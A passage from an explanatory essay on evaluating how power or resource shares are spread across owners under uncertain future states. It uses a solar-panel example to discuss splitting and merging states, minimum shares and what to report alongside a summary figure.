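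Splitting states in this way can lower the smallest share but never raise it, because an average can't be below all the numbers that went into it. If we split states finely enough, everyone's smallest share is zero, since every owner has some possible future in which lightning destroys all their panels.

Merging states has the opposite problem. If we count panels of both colors together, Victor has 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Nobody could tell from this figure that a blue sun would leave him with nothing. Heitzig and Potham warn of a similar danger in their own approach, where the level of detail chosen for the robot's world model could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate results.

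A reasonable rule is to separate two possibilities when agents disagree about the relative value of resources in them. Suppose Ada gives light-blue and dark-blue suns a probability of 0.05 each, and Ben gives them 0.35 each. They disagree about how likely a blue sun is, but both would exchange light-blue energy for dark-blue energy one for one, and both put Tess's average share under a blue sun at 10%, so merging the shades hides no disagreement between them. If Ben instead gave light blue 0.6 and dark blue 0.1, he would put that average at 15.4%, and the shades should stay separate. The same rule works if the agents differ in how much they care about each shade.

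By this test, the evaluator can usually leave out lightning, because people roughly agree on how likely it is. But the smallest share and the geometric mean depend on how uneven the shares are, even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. If the purpose is to detect when an owner would lose most of their power, an evaluator who uses either figure should also list separately any state in which that would happen. It helps to fix the list of states before calculating anyone's score.

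### What to report with the number

If the purpose of the figure is unclear, the lowest expected share over a stated range of priors is a reasonable default, because it never reverses a ranking on which all those priors agree. A report on Sami, Tess and Uma could then include:

- the states, green and blue, and the reason for not dividing them further;
- each owner's power vector, which is (15%, 2.5%) for Sami, (10%, 10%) for Tess and (8.3%, 12.5%) for Uma;
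- the summary, here the lowest expected share, and the question that led the evaluator to choose it;
- the priors behind it, here every probability of green from 0.3 to 0.9;
- whether the ranking survives other reasonable priors.

In this case, Tess stays first for any range that extends both above and below 0.6. Uma's second place is less secure, since Sami would overtake her if the range started above 0.5 instead of at 0.3. A ranking by expected share under a single prior would be even less secure, because Sami leads and Uma comes last for every probability above 0.6, and the order reverses below 0.6.
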